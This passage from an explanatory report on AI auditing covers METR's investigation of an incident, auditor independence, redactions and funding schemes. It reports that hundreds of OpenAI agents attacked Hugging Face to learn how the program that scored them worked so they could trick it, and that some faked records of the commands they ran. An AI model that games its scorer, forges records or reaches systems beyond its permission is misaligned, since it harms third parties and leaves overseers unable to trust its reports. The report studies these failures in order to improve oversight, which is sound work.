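| 5–6 August | about 285 | 180 million |
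| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | 400 million |

OpenAI had selected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the attack. The final set covered the vast majority of agents that had used the main message board. Without the third visit, the team would have worked from less than a quarter of that set. The researchers credit OpenAI's openness with greatly improving their report, but a less willing developer could have stopped after two days.

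The team could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was probably sensible for security, but it meant nobody could rerun the model to find out how often it would behave the same way.

The investigation still found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked, not to steal answers. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The agents' written reasoning was important evidence of their motives, and an auditor who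 saw only their outputs could not have read it.

To estimate how complete their data was, the researchers also took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, which is a useful estimate of one part of coverage.

The researchers had no such estimate of what they missed within the transcripts. The transcripts were so long that AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and about 5% of the attacking agents had run the same model. A search for faked records missed several known cases. An AI analyst also described a malicious submission to Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. The researchers found no sign that the AI analysts had lied, but could not rule it out. They might have measured the miss rate by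 planting faked records among the transcripts, although this would have taken time from a six-day investigation.

The team also knew from the start that a serious violation had occurred. An auditor who has to find out whether anything is wrong would have a harder job, so the results are weak evidence about the detection power of a routine audit with the same access.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the team's private report had contained over 100. METR says OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those the public report acknowledges. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and used roughly $400,000 worth on the investigation.

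METR also admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This worry affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions.

### Does embedding gain detection at the expense of independence?

Goyal, Cen and Ho found that extra queries can't always make up for limited access. An embedded evaluator can also ask staff why they left out a test or what they did after a strange result. These are strong reasons to expect embedding to raise detection power, though nobody has measured by how much.

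METR has worked closely with Anthropic and still disagreed with it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These reviews are good evidence that evaluators with access don't always agree with the developer. But they come from one unusually well-known evaluator, and readers can't see any disagreements that an evaluator decided not to publish.

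Developers have several reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. According to Reuters, developers also fear that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. They have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Such a bar would protect secrets, but it would also shrink an already small pool of evaluators and prevent the same person from comparing two companies' practices.

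These concerns can conflict with the public's need for evidence. A separate METR study, published on the same day as the November review, measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks that concerned METR.

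His argument is plausible for the technical details, but outsiders can't judge whether every redaction was necessary. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this study, which began before the embedded programme. The newer terms allow redactions only in narrow categories, so readers should get more evidence if Anthropic applies them strictly.

The share of violations that the public learns about is an evaluator's detection power multiplied by the chance that it can publish what it finds. If an outside evaluator found 40% of violations and published them all, and an embedded one found 80% but published only half of them, the public would learn of 40% either way. The embedded evaluator would still do more good if the developer fixed the unpublished problems, but if the developer didn't, customers would have no warning of them.

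Evaluators may also become more lenient as they get to know a developer's staff. In the factory audits studied by Hugill, Short and Toffel, teams found fewer violations when a member had visited the factory before. Kalkar and colleagues cite a similar concern that AI evaluators and developers' employees share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. Anthropic compares embedding evaluators to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. However, bank examiners work for a regulator, while embedded AI evaluators are there at the developer's invitation.

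### Minimum conditions and better reports

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator needs at least open-ended query access to the model, and ideally access to its internals. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore unexpected results, enough time to be thorough, and control over the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented. The Hugging Face investigation would probably fall short on query access and scope, although the standard may not be meant for investigating past incidents.

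These conditions would prevent some of the worst audits, such as one where the evaluator has to use a fixed list of prompts. But an evaluator could meet all of them and still miss most violations if it chose poor tests or could see only the model's outputs. AEF-1 would work better as a requirement for starting an audit than as a guarantee that the audit will find violations.

Readers also need to know what conditions an evaluator worked under. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that every report state who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. They scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully each gave this information, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a full account. The average was 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and pay. Seventeen of the 20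 gave no information about selection and pay, including all seven from METR, AISI and Apollo Research.

METR's account of the Hugging Face investigation includes dates, data, credits and redactions, which brings it much closer to what an audit card requires. A card would be even more useful if it included the auditor's results on planted faults or a positive control.

The AI Assurance Levels summarize how much a reader can rely on an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic could make such an audit possible. But two auditors at the same level could have very different miss rates, because the levels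 describe what an auditor has checked for itself and what it has taken on trust.

### Separating the payer from the auditor

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring developers to pay into a common fund. An independent administrator would choose and pay the auditor. They compare the present system with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

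Some of the fund would go into a reserve for repeating audits and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor the original auditor could block its use. A separate oversight body would inspect a mix of randomly chosen, high-risk and disputed audits. Evaluators would take proficiency tests, some hidden among their ordinary cases. An auditor could report that a developer had provided too little evidence for a conclusion, so the developer couldn't get a clean report by withholding information. A neutral arbitrator would settle disputes over access.

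This proposal would combine several parts of the Gujarat reforms, including central payment and back-checks, with something like Rahman's planted violations. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The proposals address the two largest gaps in current arrangements, the developer's choice of auditor and the lack of checks for problems that auditors miss. Most of the necessary institutions don't exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues also work for evaluation organisations that might benefit from such a fund.

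A voluntary fund would be easier to start, but companies could stop contributing. Meta set up a trust with $130 million to fund the first six years of its Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on its platforms. The trust, rather than Meta, pays board members, but the board still depends on Meta to renew the funding.

Kalkar and colleagues propose paying auditors for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they find. This avoids the problems with bounties, but gives an auditor little reason to do more than the audit plan requires, so that plan would need to specify detection power. It could, for example, require 3,000 independent trials, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 1,000 trials. These would cost about $30,000 at $10 each, the average AISI spends on a cyber attempt, and up to $900,000 at $300 each, the limit Epoch AI set for each mathematics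 problem. A regulator would therefore probably have to accept lower detection power for rare faults in expensive tests.
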